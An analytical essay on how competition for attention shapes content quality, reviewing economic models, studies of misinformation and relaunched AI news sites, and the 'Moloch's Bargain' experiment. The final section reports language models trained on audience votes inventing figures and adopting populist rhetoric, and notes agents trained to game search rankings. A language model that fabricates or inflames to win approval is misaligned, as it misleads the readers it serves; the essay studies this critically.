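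In the model, a firm has limited capacity to inform. It gives weights *b*₀, *b*₁ and *b*₂ to the common question and the two divisive ones, and the squares of the weights can add up to at most 1. A firm that gives the common question a weight of 0.8 can give a single divisive question at most 0.6. If it cuts the common question's weight to 0.6, it can raise the divisive question's weight to 0.8.

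A firm with few competitors does best by covering what everybody wants to know. As competitors multiply, that approach wins fewer customers, so each firm shifts towards the concerns of a particular group. People become better informed about what matters to them and pay less for that information. But they learn about different things and disagree more, and in a large enough society the resulting policy decisions leave everyone worse off.

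None of these firms exaggerates or lies. In the warehouse-fire example, one channel might cover insurance claims and another the fire brigade's response time, and neither would need to call the fire a toxic inferno in its title. Rivals that specialise like this move apart in subject matter. In an escalation race they would all become more extreme, so researchers could tell the two apart by tracking both the topics and the tone of competing channels. Politics would be a hard case, because a channel that specialises in one party's supporters can win clicks by attacking the other party.

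Competition for attention can also make sources more alike. In Galperti and Trevino's *Coordination Motives and Competition for Attention in Information Markets* (2020), sources choose how accurate and how clear to be, and earn money only from the attention they receive. One combination of accuracy and clarity yields the most profit for its cost. As more sources enter, each gets less attention, until all the remaining sources offer that combination, even if readers would prefer more variety.

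In Perego and Yuksel's model, firms charge readers and can set a separate price for each one. In Galperti and Trevino's model, sources are free to read, as most AI-run channels are, so it is probably the better guide to those channels' style. However, it describes coverage of a single topic, so channels could specialise by subject and still use much the same style without contradicting it.

AI summaries could push publishers to specialise further. Liu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Information Synthesis and Content Polarization*, add to Perego and Yuksel's framework an AI service that combines information from many sources. In their model, an unreliable service has no effect, while a moderately reliable one forces publishers to cut prices even though nobody switches to it. Once the service is reliable enough, it attracts the readers least well matched to any publisher. Publishers then have less reason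 to cover what everyone needs to know, and tailor their work more closely to the readers who remain. The effect is weaker when there are more publishers.

Some evidence suggests that human creators move away from AI competition. Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, studied Pixiv, a platform for anime- and manga-style art, after the launch of a prominent image generator. Illustrators whose characters attracted more AI images cut their uploads more than other illustrators did. Those with greater exposure to AI also differentiated their work by avoiding tags common on AI images and drawing on a wider range of franchises. In a later version of the study, Kim and colleagues add that illustrations lost viewers' attention, while comic artists were less affected because a comic needs a consistent style from one panel to the next.

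### What cheaper production changes

AI can lower the cost of quality as well as the cost of gaming. In the two-creator case, suppose the cost of quality halves while gaming stays free. Creators can then produce qualities from 0 to 2, and the average quality shown doubles to 4/3. But average gaming also rises, from *a* + 2/3 to *a* + 4/3, and users' utility stays at zero. Under quality ranking, their utility would have risen by 2/3.

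If production costs kept falling, content on such a platform would become steadily more sensational and better made, even if no new rivals arrived. A study that tracked only titles would find what looked like an escalation race, although cheaper production was driving the trend. The prediction applies only to the parts of quality that AI makes cheaper, such as script editing, which a language model can do for almost nothing. It doesn't cover work that still requires a person, such as going to the warehouse.

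Cheap production also affects who enters the market. *Entry Barriers in Content Markets* (Zhu, Xie and Cheung, 2025) studies creators who compete for a fixed pool of money. If *n* identical creators share a pool of 1, each receives 1/*n* on average and can't afford to spend more than that. If the number of creators could grow without limit, average quality would therefore fall towards zero.

Whether new creators keep joining depends on how the platform pays. Suppose it pays by rank, all creators have the same costs, and a perfect item costs more to make than the entire payment pool. If a newcomer's arrival doesn't increase the payment for any rank and existing creators don't change their behavior, the newcomer can't make a profit at any level of quality.

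If the platform instead pays in proportion to quality, a newcomer can profit whenever the first small amount of quality costs less per unit than the payment pool divided by everyone else's total quality. If that total is 50, the threshold is 2% of the pool per unit. A human creator may not be able to produce a mediocre video that cheaply, but an automated channel probably can. Zhu and colleagues interpret quality as the chance that a user who sees an item engages with it, so a lurid title could raise an item's quality in this sense. YouTube's Shorts pool, which pays by share of views, is closer to proportional payment than to payment by rank.

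Lower production costs can raise quality. Zhu and colleagues give an example in which the best two of three creators split the pool, and quality is capped at 1. When a perfect item costs as much as the whole pool, no creator makes anything above 0.5. When it costs 40% of the pool, each creator makes a perfect item about 77% of the time and something below 0.5 otherwise. At 25%, all three always make perfect items. Their work is then equal in quality, so on a platform that ranked by engagement they could compete only by gaming the ranking.

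Generative AI seems to have improved the selection in one online image marketplace. Stanford GSB describes research by Goldberg and Lam, who found that the total number of images rose sharply after AI images entered, while the number of human-made images fell dramatically. Competition, quality and variety all increased, and customers often preferred the AI images. Buyers can see an image before paying for it, which leaves little room for clickbait, whereas viewers have to click on a video title before they can see the content.

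Cheap production may also favour specialisation. *Why Slop Matters* (2026) argues that people would consume a vast range of highly specialised content whose audiences were once too small to justify making it. If that content now costs almost nothing to make, an operator can serve many small audiences instead of competing for a large one. But AI also takes some of those audiences away. In Krasowski's (2026) model of the internet, AI lowers the cost of creating a site but also answers questions that would otherwise have sent people there, so the supply of online information could rise or fall.

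### Where automated creators depart from the model

Immorlica and colleagues assume that the platform can score every item and knows which ones each user would reject. Both become harder as the number of items grows. *After One-Click Video* (2026) simulates a platform that judges new content by showing it to some users first. When production rose above three to five times its past level, the platform could no longer pick out good content, and users and advertising revenue declined. The simulation rests on illustrative rules, so the threshold means little, but users certainly have limited attention for testing new items. If a platform can measure only the first click, it will reward gaming that attracts clicks and miss quality that users need ten minutes to appreciate.

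In the model, users also judge an item correctly before they consume it, but clickbait works because real users can't. If users discover the gaming only after clicking, their tolerance no longer limits how much of it a creator can use in a single item, and any limit has to come from the creator's loss of credibility over time.

The model also assumes that the platform shows only the top-scoring item, whereas real feeds show many. If the platform in the two-creator case shows the higher-scoring item three times in four and the other one the rest of the time, winning is worth only 0.5 more than losing, so creators offer quality of at most 0.5. They still game to the limit, because gaming takes no effort and any advantage in rank is worth having. Spreading exposure more evenly would therefore reduce effort on quality in this case without helping users.

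Golrezaei, Hajiaghayi and Shin (2026), in *Optimal Contest Beyond Convexity*, study how a platform should divide exposure among creators who compete only on quality. They prove that showing only the top item gives users the best content. If the goal is instead to maximize the average quality of everything on the platform, and each improvement takes more effort than the last, the platform should give equal exposure to every item except the worst.

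Golrezaei and colleagues also prove that if exposure depends on rank, there is no equilibrium in which every creator sticks to a fixed choice. In theory, creators randomise instead. A content agent that someone adjusts every evening is more likely to respond to what its rival did that day than to randomise, so the result could be very different.

Suppose the two creators in the worked case take turns, each choosing the most profitable reply to the other's latest item, with quality set in steps of 0.1. If one offers quality 0, the other offers 0.1. The first replies with 0.2, and they continue up to 0.9. Another step would leave no profit even for the winner, so the next creator returns to 0. The other can now win with 0.1, and the climb begins again. Gaming rises with quality, from *a* to *a* + 0.9, and then collapses. Researchers who took measurements only during the climb would wrongly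 conclude that the escalation never ends.

Many publishers seem to copy their competitors rather than try to outdo them. *A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) describes a well-documented habit of "mimicking the winner" in contests for search rankings, in which less successful publishers adopt the strategies of those at the top. It occurs among humans, among language-model agents, and when the two compete. A publisher who only matches the leading item splits the audience with it, so pure imitation would make content more alike without making it more extreme. Imperfect copying could still start an escalation if some copies happened to be more extreme than the original and outranked it.

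In *CHASE*, a simulation of writers adapting to an AI ranker, creators imitated the winners without anticipating what rivals would do. In each of 20 rounds, they revised about 29% of the documents outside the top tenth to share more of the winners' features. Average quality barely changed in several domains and rose in retail. The ranker rewarded document features rather than human clicks, and the model that rewrote the documents was instructed to preserve factual claims, so sensationalism had less opportunity to emerge than it would on a real platform.

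Training could make agents more strategic. *RLRF* (2025) trains language models to rank as highly as possible in search contests, using reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to the rewards it earns. The agents have to learn what the search engine ranks highly and how to adapt to their opponents. An agent that learned to stay one step ahead of a rival would behave more like the creators in the climb from 0 to 0.9 than like an imitator.

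## How audiences can punish or tolerate low quality

Viewers who click on a misleading title may stop trusting that channel or become choosier about everything they watch. Mathematical models suggest that both reactions can keep quality up, but can fail to when new outlets are cheap to start or good items become hard to find.

### Spending credibility to gain attention

*How media competition fuels the spread of misinformation* (Amini, Bayiz et al., 2025) models a contest between two political camps that each control half of the news sources. In every news cycle, each source publishes either a factual story or misinformation. The researchers define misinformation as news that is at least partly incorrect, sensational, and distributed to manipulate the public, so a lurid but accurate story doesn't count. In the model, misinformation attracts more attention immediately but lowers the source's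 credibility later.

The state of the game consists of everyone's opinions and every source's credibility. Each source's political position is fixed. The main simulations have 500 people and 10 sources. The camps know each source's credibility but see public opinion only through a rough poll.

After each story, a source's credibility *c* changes to

*λc* + (1 − *λ*)*a*

where *a* is 1 for a factual story and 0 for misinformation, and *λ*, between 0 and 1, is the length of the public's memory. Every source starts with a credibility of 1. If *λ* is 0.9, for example, one false story takes a trusted source down to 0.9, and ten in a row take it to 0.35. Ten true stories would then bring it back only to 0.77.

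A story's pull on a reader falls with the distance *D* between the reader's opinion and the source's. With the paper's main parameter values, the pull is

exp(−5 × *f* × *g* × *D*), where *g* = 1 + 2(1 − (*c* + *a*)/2)(1 − *v*)

Here *f* is 2 for a true story and 1 for a false one, so false stories reach further. The reader's susceptibility, *v*, runs from 0 for someone who cares about accuracy and credibility to 1 for someone who ignores both. The table shows the pull on a reader at a distance of 0.2, before the model scales the pulls on each reader to a fixed total.

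| Reader and source | True story | False story |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptical reader, fully credible source | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Sceptical reader, discredited source | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Susceptible reader, any source | 0.14 | 0.37 |

With these values, a false story always attracts at least as much immediate attention as a true one. Even a complete sceptic gives a trusted source's false story as much weight as a true one, so only the loss of future credibility discourages lying. A discredited source that wants to reform has to accept a smaller audience until its record improves, because its true stories attract less attention than its false ones.

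### Why one side's escalation draws the other's

The camps compete for committed supporters rather than clicks. A half-committed supporter counts for only 18% as much as a fully committed one, and whatever one camp gains, the other loses. The researchers look for a quantal response equilibrium, in which each camp usually picks its better strategies but sometimes makes mistakes.

In that equilibrium, hyperpartisan outlets publish most of the misinformation. They use their initial credibility to gather followers before sceptics learn to discount them. Centrist outlets stay mostly truthful because their credibility lets them influence people on the other side.

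Amini and colleagues then made the right-hand camp publish more misinformation than it would in equilibrium. The left-hand camp's best response was to publish more as well. When the right-hand camp published no misinformation, it lost influence. How the pulls are scaled probably explains much of this, because if the total pull on a reader is fixed, a false story that pulls harder leaves less for every other source.

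This is an escalation race, but it has a limit. The equilibrium appears to be stable, so a camp that goes beyond it does better by returning to it. The process can also run in reverse. A biased but highly credible outlet gives the opposing camp a reason to publish more facts.

In this model, as the camps make fewer random mistakes, they choose more extreme strategies and public opinion becomes more polarised. A content agent tuned on detailed audience data might behave more like a camp that makes few mistakes than like an erratic human editor. The camp that starts with fewer supporters also relies more on misinformation, which suggests that a struggling channel may escalate before a popular one.

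A more sceptical public does not always get more truthful outlets either. When the researchers moved from a very susceptible population to a mixed one, the outlets' average credibility fell. Sceptics gathered in the political centre, where misinformation had little effect on them, and the camps competed harder for the susceptible people who remained. When the researchers raised the penalty for low credibility past a certain point, the camps swapped their outlets' roles, keeping the hyperpartisan ones credible and publishing misinformation through the centrist ones.

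Amini and colleagues compared the model with ratings of 223 news sources from Ad Fontes Media, a company that assesses reliability and political bias. In both, centrist sources had the highest ratings and the most partisan sources the lowest. But when each camp in the model could freely choose every source's actions, credibility ended up near 0 or 1, whereas the real ratings decline smoothly towards the extremes. The researchers suggest that this difference arises because like-minded outlets pass stories to one another and real parties have only limited control over the press.

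Limiting the camps to nine preset patterns of behaviour may make the result more realistic, but the choice of patterns also restricts what the model can produce. The ratings cover only one point in time. Partisan outlets might be less reliable because they have smaller newsrooms, for example, and the comparison cannot separate that explanation from rivalry.

The model's biggest limitation for studying sensationalism is that it allows only a choice between true and false content. Amini and colleagues acknowledge that misleading framing may not damage trust the way outright falsehood does.

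### Readers who leave and come back

Credibility restrains a source only if readers pay attention to its record. *The distorting effects of producer strategies* (Stewart, Arechar and colleagues, 2024) models readers who want accurate news but are somewhat inattentive, and a site that wants them to engage with false stories. The site does best by publishing more false stories when engagement is high and more true ones when it drops. When readers drift away, the site becomes more accurate, so they return, and the false stories increase again.

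False stories can therefore get more engagement than true ones even though readers dislike them, because the site publishes them when its readers are most active. The site needn't plan this. Similar patterns appeared when simulated producers adjusted their strategies by trial and error, which is roughly how an operator tunes a content agent. However, those producers benefited only from engagement with false stories, and a channel that earns the same from any view has less reason to favour false ones.

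Stewart and colleagues also found a strong preference for accurate stories both in a sample of 511 people from the general population and among 119 Twitter users who had shared links to fake news. The researchers then combined 20,000 accuracy ratings of 1,000 stories from 40 outlets with Facebook engagement figures. Less accurate stories tended to get more engagement at misinformation sites and less at mainstream outlets. This fits the model, though the accurate and inaccurate stories may also have differed in subject.

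### Selective and passive viewers

Viewers can also react to the whole market by searching harder for good items, whoever made them. In *An Attention Economy Model of Co-Evolution Between Content Quality and Audience Selectivity* (Chujyo, Okada and colleagues, 2026), producers and consumers both adapt over time, unlike in the static ranking model of quality and gaming. Producers choose high or low effort. Consumers choose to be selective, which carries a search cost, or passive, picking items at random. In both groups, people gradually copy whichever choice has the higher payoff.

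Each of *m* producers makes one item, and each consumer can view a share *s* of the items. Producers earn the same amount per view regardless of quality. Consumers benefit more from a high-effort item than from a low-effort one, and the difference is the quality gap.

Suppose a share *x* of the items are high-effort. When *x* is at least *s*, a selective consumer can fill every slot with good items, while a passive one gets a share *x* of good items by luck. Being selective is then worth *m* × *s* × (1 − *x*) × the quality gap, before the search cost. This advantage shrinks as good items become common, because random picks do nearly as well. When *x* is below *s*, there aren't enough good items to fill the slots, and the advantage shrinks as they become rarer. It is therefore greatest when *x* equals *s*. The market is certain to collapse if even that maximum is too small to cover the cost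 of searching:

*m* × *s* × (1 − *s*) × quality gap < search cost

Consumers then give up searching. High-effort items get no more views than low-effort ones but cost more to make, so producers stop making them. The payment per view doesn't appear in the condition, so raising it can't keep high-effort items in a market where searching is never worthwhile.

If searching can be worthwhile for consumers, two other outcomes are possible. In what Chujyo and colleagues call the coexistence regime, some consumers are selective and some are passive, and high-effort and low-effort producers survive together. When quality falls, more consumers start searching, which rewards effort, and when quality recovers, some of them stop. These swings get smaller until the shares of each type of consumer and producer settle. In the boundary regime, every consumer is selective, but they provide enough views to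 make high effort worthwhile for only some producers.

Collapse remains possible in all three regimes and is always locally stable, so a market that gets close to it will collapse fully. Producers gain too little from effort when almost nobody in the audience is selective, and the audience has no reason to search for better content when almost no producers make an effort.

The paper's coexistence example has 20 items, of which each of 100 consumers can view half. The quality gap is 3, the search cost is 2, producers earn 1 per view, and high effort costs 2. The left side of the collapse condition is 20 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 3 = 15, far above the search cost. The shares at which the market settles are:

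- high-effort producers: 1 − 2/(3 × 20 × 0.5) = 0.933, or about 93%
- selective consumers: 2/(1 × 100 × 0.5) × 0.933 = 0.037, or just under 4%

Such a small selective group is enough because a producer needs only two extra views to make high effort worthwhile. Four selective consumers with ten views each provide about 40 views, or roughly two for each of the 19 or so good items. Everyone else can pick at random and still see mostly good content.

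However, the market needs to start with enough high-effort producers and selective consumers. With these numbers, if fewer than about 7% of producers make a high effort and fewer than about 4% of consumers are selective, both shares shrink to zero. If both shares start somewhat higher, they grow instead.

Low effort in this model differs from sensationalism. No viewer in the model enjoys a low-effort item more than a high-effort one, and Chujyo and colleagues leave the special appeal of sensational and partisan content to future work. For viewers who like lurid videos, the quality gap may be small or even negative, in which case they would have no reason to search for sober ones.

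### A flood of items

The model can also be extended to a market in which AI channels multiply the supply of items. The figures below are calculated from the model's formulas and are not results from the paper. Each consumer's attention stays at 10 items as the total grows, and the other values are the same as in the coexistence example.

| Items | Share one consumer can view | High-effort producers | Selective consumers | Search cost above which the market collapses |
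|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 93% | 4% | 15.0 |
| 200 | 5% | 93% | 37% | 28.5 |
| 2,000 | 0.5% | 25% | 100% | 29.9 |

With 200 items, random viewing is spread across ten times as many producers. Each good item still needs two extra views to be worth producing, so about ten times as many consumers must be selective. By about 540 items, everyone is selective. The 100 consumers have 1,000 views between them, enough for two views on each of 500 good items, so beyond that point every additional item is low-effort. With 2,000 items, 500 (25%) are good.

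The number of good items has nevertheless risen from about 19 to 500. Consumers are no worse off, as long as the search cost is still 2. A selective consumer sees ten good items in all three cases, and where some consumers are passive, the passive ones do equally well because they avoid the search cost. Someone who measured only the share of low-effort items would see it rise from 7% to 75% and might wrongly conclude that consumers were much worse off.

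If AI also lowers the cost of high effort, the share of good items recovers somewhat. At 2,000 items, halving that cost from 2 to 1 means each good item needs only one view, so the same audience can support 1,000 good items.

The outcome is very different if searching becomes harder. With 2,000 items, the shares of selective consumers and high-effort producers stay the same until the search cost reaches 22.5, although consumers find it harder and harder to reach the same ten good items. Above that, some consumers stop being selective. At a search cost of 24, 80% are selective and 20% of producers make a high effort. Just below 29.9, only about 10 good producers and 2 selective consumers remain, and any further increase eliminates both. Consumers lose little from this collapse, because searching already uses up nearly all the benefit of better items. But lowering the search cost again wouldn't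 by itself revive the market, since the collapse is stable even when that cost is low.

With a fixed search cost per item, the market would collapse at a much smaller number of items. The original example's cost of 2 for 20 items is 0.1 per item. At that rate, searching 200 items would cost 20, and only a third of producers would put in high effort. The market would collapse at about 290 items.

### Whether good content gets harder to find

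Chujyo and colleagues tentatively suggest that generative AI may make it harder for audiences to search for content. *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (2026) includes a similar effect in its model of the content market, where more AI material lowers prices but makes searching harder. Both assume that searching becomes harder, and better search software could offset this effect.

Some of that software looks promising. Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, added deliberately deceptive material to collections that search systems draw on. BM25, an older method that ranks pages by matching words, let through about 19% of the harmful content, and rankers built on language models were better at suppressing it. A viewer whose search tool does this well could be selective with almost no effort.

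Current AI search may not select for quality, though. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) analysed 2.8 million search results from 2024 and 2025 and found that AI search cited significantly fewer high-credibility sources and significantly more low-credibility ones than traditional search. It also describes an experiment in which reference links increased people's trust in AI answers even when the links were wrong. People who rely on such a tool might think they are being selective while rewarding much the same producers as passive viewers do.

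Viewers who judge for themselves make mistakes too. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same news article with either a real photograph or a closely matched AI image. Without a credit or label, 47% of those who saw the real photograph thought it was AI-generated, as did 46% of those who saw the AI image, so people were essentially guessing. Crediting the photographer lowered the share who mistook the real photograph for AI only to 43%.

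Which image people saw made little difference to whether they signed up for the outlet's newsletter, but those who thought the image was AI-generated were about 10 percentage points less likely to sign up, even when it was a real photograph. The researchers asked about the image after the sign-up decision and couldn't assign beliefs at random, so some of these readers may have distrusted the outlet from the start. If the belief itself reduced sign-ups, readers punished the outlet for using an AI-generated image even when it had used a real photograph.

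Mistakes like these reduce the value of being selective. If selective consumers can judge only half of the items they pick, and the other half are no better than random, their advantage over passive consumers halves. With 200 items, the market would then collapse at a search cost of about 14 instead of 28.5. This too extends the model and is not a result from Chujyo and colleagues.

Readers can avoid much of the searching by staying with an outlet they already know. *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. About 17,000 readers took one of two picture quizzes. In one, they had to spot AI-generated images, which most found very hard. In the other, they had to identify where news photographs had been taken. The AI quiz made people more worried about misinformation and slightly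 less trusting of every outlet in the survey, including *Süddeutsche Zeitung*.

But among the roughly 6,000 readers the researchers could track, those who took the AI quiz made about 2.5% more daily visits to the newspaper over the next three days than the other group. Five months later, about a third fewer of them had cancelled their subscriptions. Campante and colleagues explain this with a model in which a trustworthy source loses some trust but its alternatives lose more, so its relative value rises. Since 94% of the people who took the quizzes were already subscribers, the result is better evidence about keeping readers than about attracting new ones. An unknown outlet with equally good reporting might gain nothing from the same anxiety.

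### Disposable brands

An operator who can relaunch under a new name can escape a bad reputation. In the model of Amini and colleagues, every source starts with full credibility. If a relaunched site did too, an operator could publish only false stories, change the name after every ten, and still have an average credibility of 0.65 when *λ* is 0.9. An outlet that kept its name would have to tell the truth in 65% of its stories to maintain the same average.

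The payoff table for the two video channels suggests when this would be profitable. Against a plain rival, a channel earned 7 by going sensational and 5 by staying plain. Suppose the 7 shrinks in proportion to the channel's credibility, which readers lower after each sensational video as they would after a false story. With *λ* at 0.9, the first four sensational videos earn 7, 6.3, 5.7 and 5.1, a total of 24.1, while four plain ones would earn 20. A fifth sensational video would earn only 4.6, less than the 5 from a plain one, so the operator would do better to relaunch before making it if a new name costs less than 4.1.

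A longer public memory makes relaunching more attractive in this calculation. With *λ* at 0.99, each video does so little damage that the operator can make 34 before the next would earn less than a plain one. Relaunching is then worthwhile if it costs less than about 33.

Registering a name and generating a new site now cost almost nothing, so the main obstacle to starting over is finding an audience again. How hard that is depends on how people treat newcomers. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models this problem with strangers who meet in pairs and either cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each earns 1. Someone who cheats a cooperative partner earns 2, and the partner loses 1.

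If names are permanent and people usually stay for a while, everyone can sustain cooperation by refusing to cooperate with known cheats. But if names are free and people trust newcomers, a cheat can earn a payoff of 2 in every round by changing names each time. People can prevent this by making newcomers accept poor treatment until they have a good record. Friedman and Resnick prove that once a few players are malicious or make occasional mistakes, no other arrangement sustains much more cooperation. Distrust of newcomers is therefore unavoidable when names are free, and it harms honest newcomers too.

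For the video channel, fairly small dues would be enough to deter relaunching. If a new channel's first video earned nothing, the operator would lose the 5 that a plain video on the old channel would have earned, which is more than the 4.1 gained by relaunching. With *λ* at 0.99, deterring a relaunch would take seven unpaid videos. A feed that shows an unknown channel's first video to thousands of strangers removes these dues, but a platform can restore them by requiring new channels to reach a minimum number of views before they earn anything.

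The news site BNN Breaking seems to have tried a relaunch of this sort. According to Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *The life, death and rebirth of an AI-generated news outlet*, it started in Hong Kong in 2022, and its staff initially used an AI tool to paraphrase other outlets' articles. Pixel Envy's *BNN Breaking Was an A.I. Sham* reports that BNN largely stopped publishing in early April 2024, possibly because Google had lowered its search ranking the month before. Soon afterwards, a site called Trimfeed became active with many of the same names in its bylines, and several X accounts that had regularly linked to BNN began linking to Trimfeed.

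Keeping those accounts would have made it easier for the new site to find readers, but it also left evidence linking the two sites. After *New York Times* reporters connected them, Trimfeed stopped publishing. Outsiders can sometimes link other brands that look unrelated. Science Feedback's *Slay News' Frank Bergman isn't a real person* traced connections between one British company and two sites known for false stories, Slay News and Neon Nettle. Such investigations take much longer than setting up a website, so they are unlikely to catch more than a few of the operators who change names.

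Friedman and Resnick discuss two ways to make names harder to discard. The first is an entry fee, which lets people trust newcomers because cheats would have to pay it repeatedly, but it also keeps out honest people who expect to earn little. The second is a certificate that gives each person only one identity in a given setting, such as a group of forums, without revealing who they are. On a video platform, a channel's bad record would then stay attached to its operator, unless the operator used other people's certificates.

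## What happens when a language model is trained to win an audience

Training a language model on an audience's choices makes it more likely to produce the messages that won, along with any falsehoods they contain, even if nobody means to deceive. El and Zou measured this effect in *Moloch's Bargain*, released in October 2025 and presented at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. In most of their tests, training made a model both more popular and more likely to invent figures or use inflammatory language. But most of the increases were small, and when they changed the simulated audience, about a third of the harm measures fell.

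### Three tasks and a simulated audience

In the sales task, a model reads an Amazon product description and writes a one-paragraph pitch. In the election task, it turns a congressional candidate's biography into a short campaign speech. In the social media task, it writes a post about a news article from CNN or the *Daily Mail*. Each task had 1,024 source texts for training and another 1,024 for testing. The prompts called for both success and honesty. The social media prompt, for example, specified a post "aimed at getting the most likes, while staying faithful to the facts".

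GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, simulated an audience of 20 personas, each with a short biography. The two biographies printed in the paper describe film characters, Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and an embittered actor from *Galaxy Quest*. Each persona read two messages, wrote some thoughts about them and chose one to buy, vote for or like.

The personas saw only the two messages, not the source text, so they had little chance of noticing, for example, that a post about a bombing had an invented death toll. They also had no memory of earlier posts and couldn't refuse to choose, so the experiment had no equivalent of the loss of credibility or readership that can restrain a real outlet. El and Zou acknowledge that real users, who can draw on outside knowledge, might penalise fabrication and so reduce the harm.

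### Two ways to train on the audience's choices

El and Zou trained two small models with downloadable weights, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each with about 8 billion parameters. For each source text, the model wrote two drafts, reasoning before each one, and the personas voted on the drafts.

Rejection fine-tuning trains the model on the draft that won the most votes and discards the other. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is

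*L*<sub>RFT</sub>(*θ*) = −E[log *π*<sub>*θ*</sub>(*m*<sub>*y*</sub> | *a*)]

Here *a* is the source text, *m*<sub>*y*</sub> is the winning draft with its reasoning, and *π*<sub>*θ*</sub>(*m*<sub>*y*</sub> | *a*) is the probability that a model with parameters *θ* writes that draft from that source. E is the average over the training examples. The loss falls as the winning drafts become more probable. It has no term for accuracy, so a winning draft with a false figure counts as much as one without.

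El and Zou's other method, text feedback, also trains the model to predict what each persona thought of the two drafts:

*L*<sub>TFB</sub>(*θ*) = *L*<sub>RFT</sub>(*θ*) − *λ*E[∑<sub>*i*</sub> log *π*<sub>*θ*</sub>(*t*<sub>*i*</sub> | *a*, *m*₁, *m*₂)]

In this formula, *t*<sub>*i*</sub> is what persona *i* wrote, the sum covers all 20 personas, and *λ*, which El and Zou set to 1, controls how much the predictions matter. A comment can identify the sentence that won the persona over or put it off, while a vote applies to the whole draft.

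Each training run took one or two hours on a single graphics processor. A small content farm could afford that, if it had a real or simulated audience to supply the votes.

### Gains and harms side by side

El and Zou measured success by having the personas choose between messages from each trained model and its untrained version. Equally good models would each win 50% of the choices, so the table gives the trained model's gain in percentage points above 50.

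To measure harm, they used probes, in which a second model, GPT-4o, checks each message for a harmful feature. The table shows the percentage of messages the probes flagged, with the relative change from the untrained model in brackets. "RFT" is rejection fine-tuning and "TFB" is text feedback.

| Task and model | Gain, RFT / TFB | Harm | Untrained | RFT | TFB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.08 / 0.52 | Misrepresentation | 0.91 | 1.43 (+57.1%) | 1.27 (+39.6%) |
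| Sales, Llama | 6.26 / 5.93 | Misrepresentation | 2.28 | 2.41 (+5.7%) | 2.60 (+14.0%) |
| Elections, Qwen | 2.41 / 3.04 | Disinformation | 5.70 | 6.97 (+22.3%) | 7.23 (+26.8%) |
| | | Populism | 26.69 | 30.01 (+12.5%) | 29.87 (+11.9%) |
| Elections, Llama | 4.16 / 4.87 | Disinformation | 5.08 | 6.41 (+26.2%) | 6.41 (+26.2%) |
| | | Populism | 23.02 | 24.45 (+6.2%) | 24.97 (+8.5%) |
| Social media, Qwen | 5.44 / 7.51 | Disinformation | 1.66 | 3.97 (+139.2%) | 4.79 (+188.6%) |
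| | | Unsafe encouragement | 1.60 | 1.69 (+5.6%) | 1.86 (+16.3%) |
| Social media, Llama | 2.82 / 2.43 | Disinformation | 7.78 | 6.64 (−14.7%) | 5.53 (−28.9%) |
| | | Unsafe encouragement | 0.98 | 1.24 (+26.5%) | 1.37 (+39.8%) |

Every trained model beat its untrained version, and 18 of the 20 harm rates rose. The largest relative increase, 188.6%, amounts to about 31 more posts with invented figures per thousand. Llama's rate of such posts fell from 78 per thousand to 66 or 55, while it also won more likes. After text feedback, Llama still invented figures slightly more often than Qwen.

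Averaging the relative changes hides this. The paper gives the average change in social media disinformation as 47.4% in one table and 71.1% in another. The figures differ because the lower one counts the two untrained models as zeros. Both depend heavily on Qwen's low starting rate. Averaging the two models' rates first shows disinformation rising from 4.7% of posts to 5.2%, an increase of about 11%.

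Many of the changes also involve very few messages. Qwen's 57.1% increase in misrepresentation, for example, is a rise from about 9 to about 15 pitches out of 1,024. By a rough calculation that treats messages as independent, only three of the 20 changes are too large to attribute to chance: Qwen's two increases in social media disinformation and, narrowly, Llama's decrease under text feedback. El and Zou ran each probe three times and report how much the results varied, but this measures only the inconsistency of the labelling, and a second training run might have produced a different model. The fact that so many rates rose together is better evidence than most of the individual increases, although the two training methods share a baseline and so aren't independent tests.

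El and Zou also report a strong positive correlation between gains and harms in 8 of 10 cases. Their tables give only three data points per case, and one is the untrained model, at zero on both scales, so a positive correlation is likely whenever both training methods raise both quantities.

The measured harms can't account for most of the gains. Under text feedback, Qwen's share of likes rose by 7.5 points, while the share of its posts with invented figures rose by 3.1 points. Even if every additional fabrication turned a certain loss into a certain win, they would explain less than half of the gain. By the same calculation, the measured harm in Llama's sales pitches explains at most 0.3 points of a 5.9-point gain. The audience must have mostly rewarded other features, perhaps clearer or livelier writing, and the harms were a by-product.

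### Mismatched figures in the abstract

The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures, both for Llama, come from different training methods. Rejection fine-tuning raised sales by 6.3 points and misrepresentation by 5.7%, while text feedback raised sales by 5.9 points and misrepresentation by 14.0%.

The election figures also come from different models. The 4.9-point gain in vote share comes from Llama trained with text feedback, while the 22.3% rise in disinformation and the 12.5% rise in populism come from Qwen trained with rejection fine-tuning, which gained only 2.4 points. With Llama, disinformation rose 26.2% and populism 8.5%, so combining the two models' figures understates the rise in disinformation that accompanied the 4.9-point gain and overstates the rise in populism. The three social media figures, by contrast, all describe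 Qwen trained with text feedback. El and Zou's ICML abstract repeats these pairings.

The abstract also compares gains measured in percentage points above an even split with harms measured relative to their starting rates. A "7.5% engagement boost" means Qwen won 57.5% of the likes instead of 50%, a relative increase of 15%. Total engagement stayed the same because every persona had to like one of the two posts.

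### What the probes count as harm

The disinformation probe checks whether a message contains numbers or other quantitative claims that are missing from the source. It would miss an invented quotation, and it could flag a correct population figure that wasn't in the article. The misrepresentation probe is oddly worded for its purpose, because it checks whether a pitch recommends or minimises unfair or deceptive conduct rather than whether the pitch itself deceives.

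None of the probes measures sensationalism directly, so the lurid but accurate post about the Quetta bombing would pass both social media probes. The populism probe comes closest, because it checks for charged phrases such as "take back" or "the system is broken". One model's speech presented a candidate as a defender of the Constitution before training, but attacked "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution" afterwards. This kind of hostility towards an opposing group also won clicks in Upworthy's headline tests.

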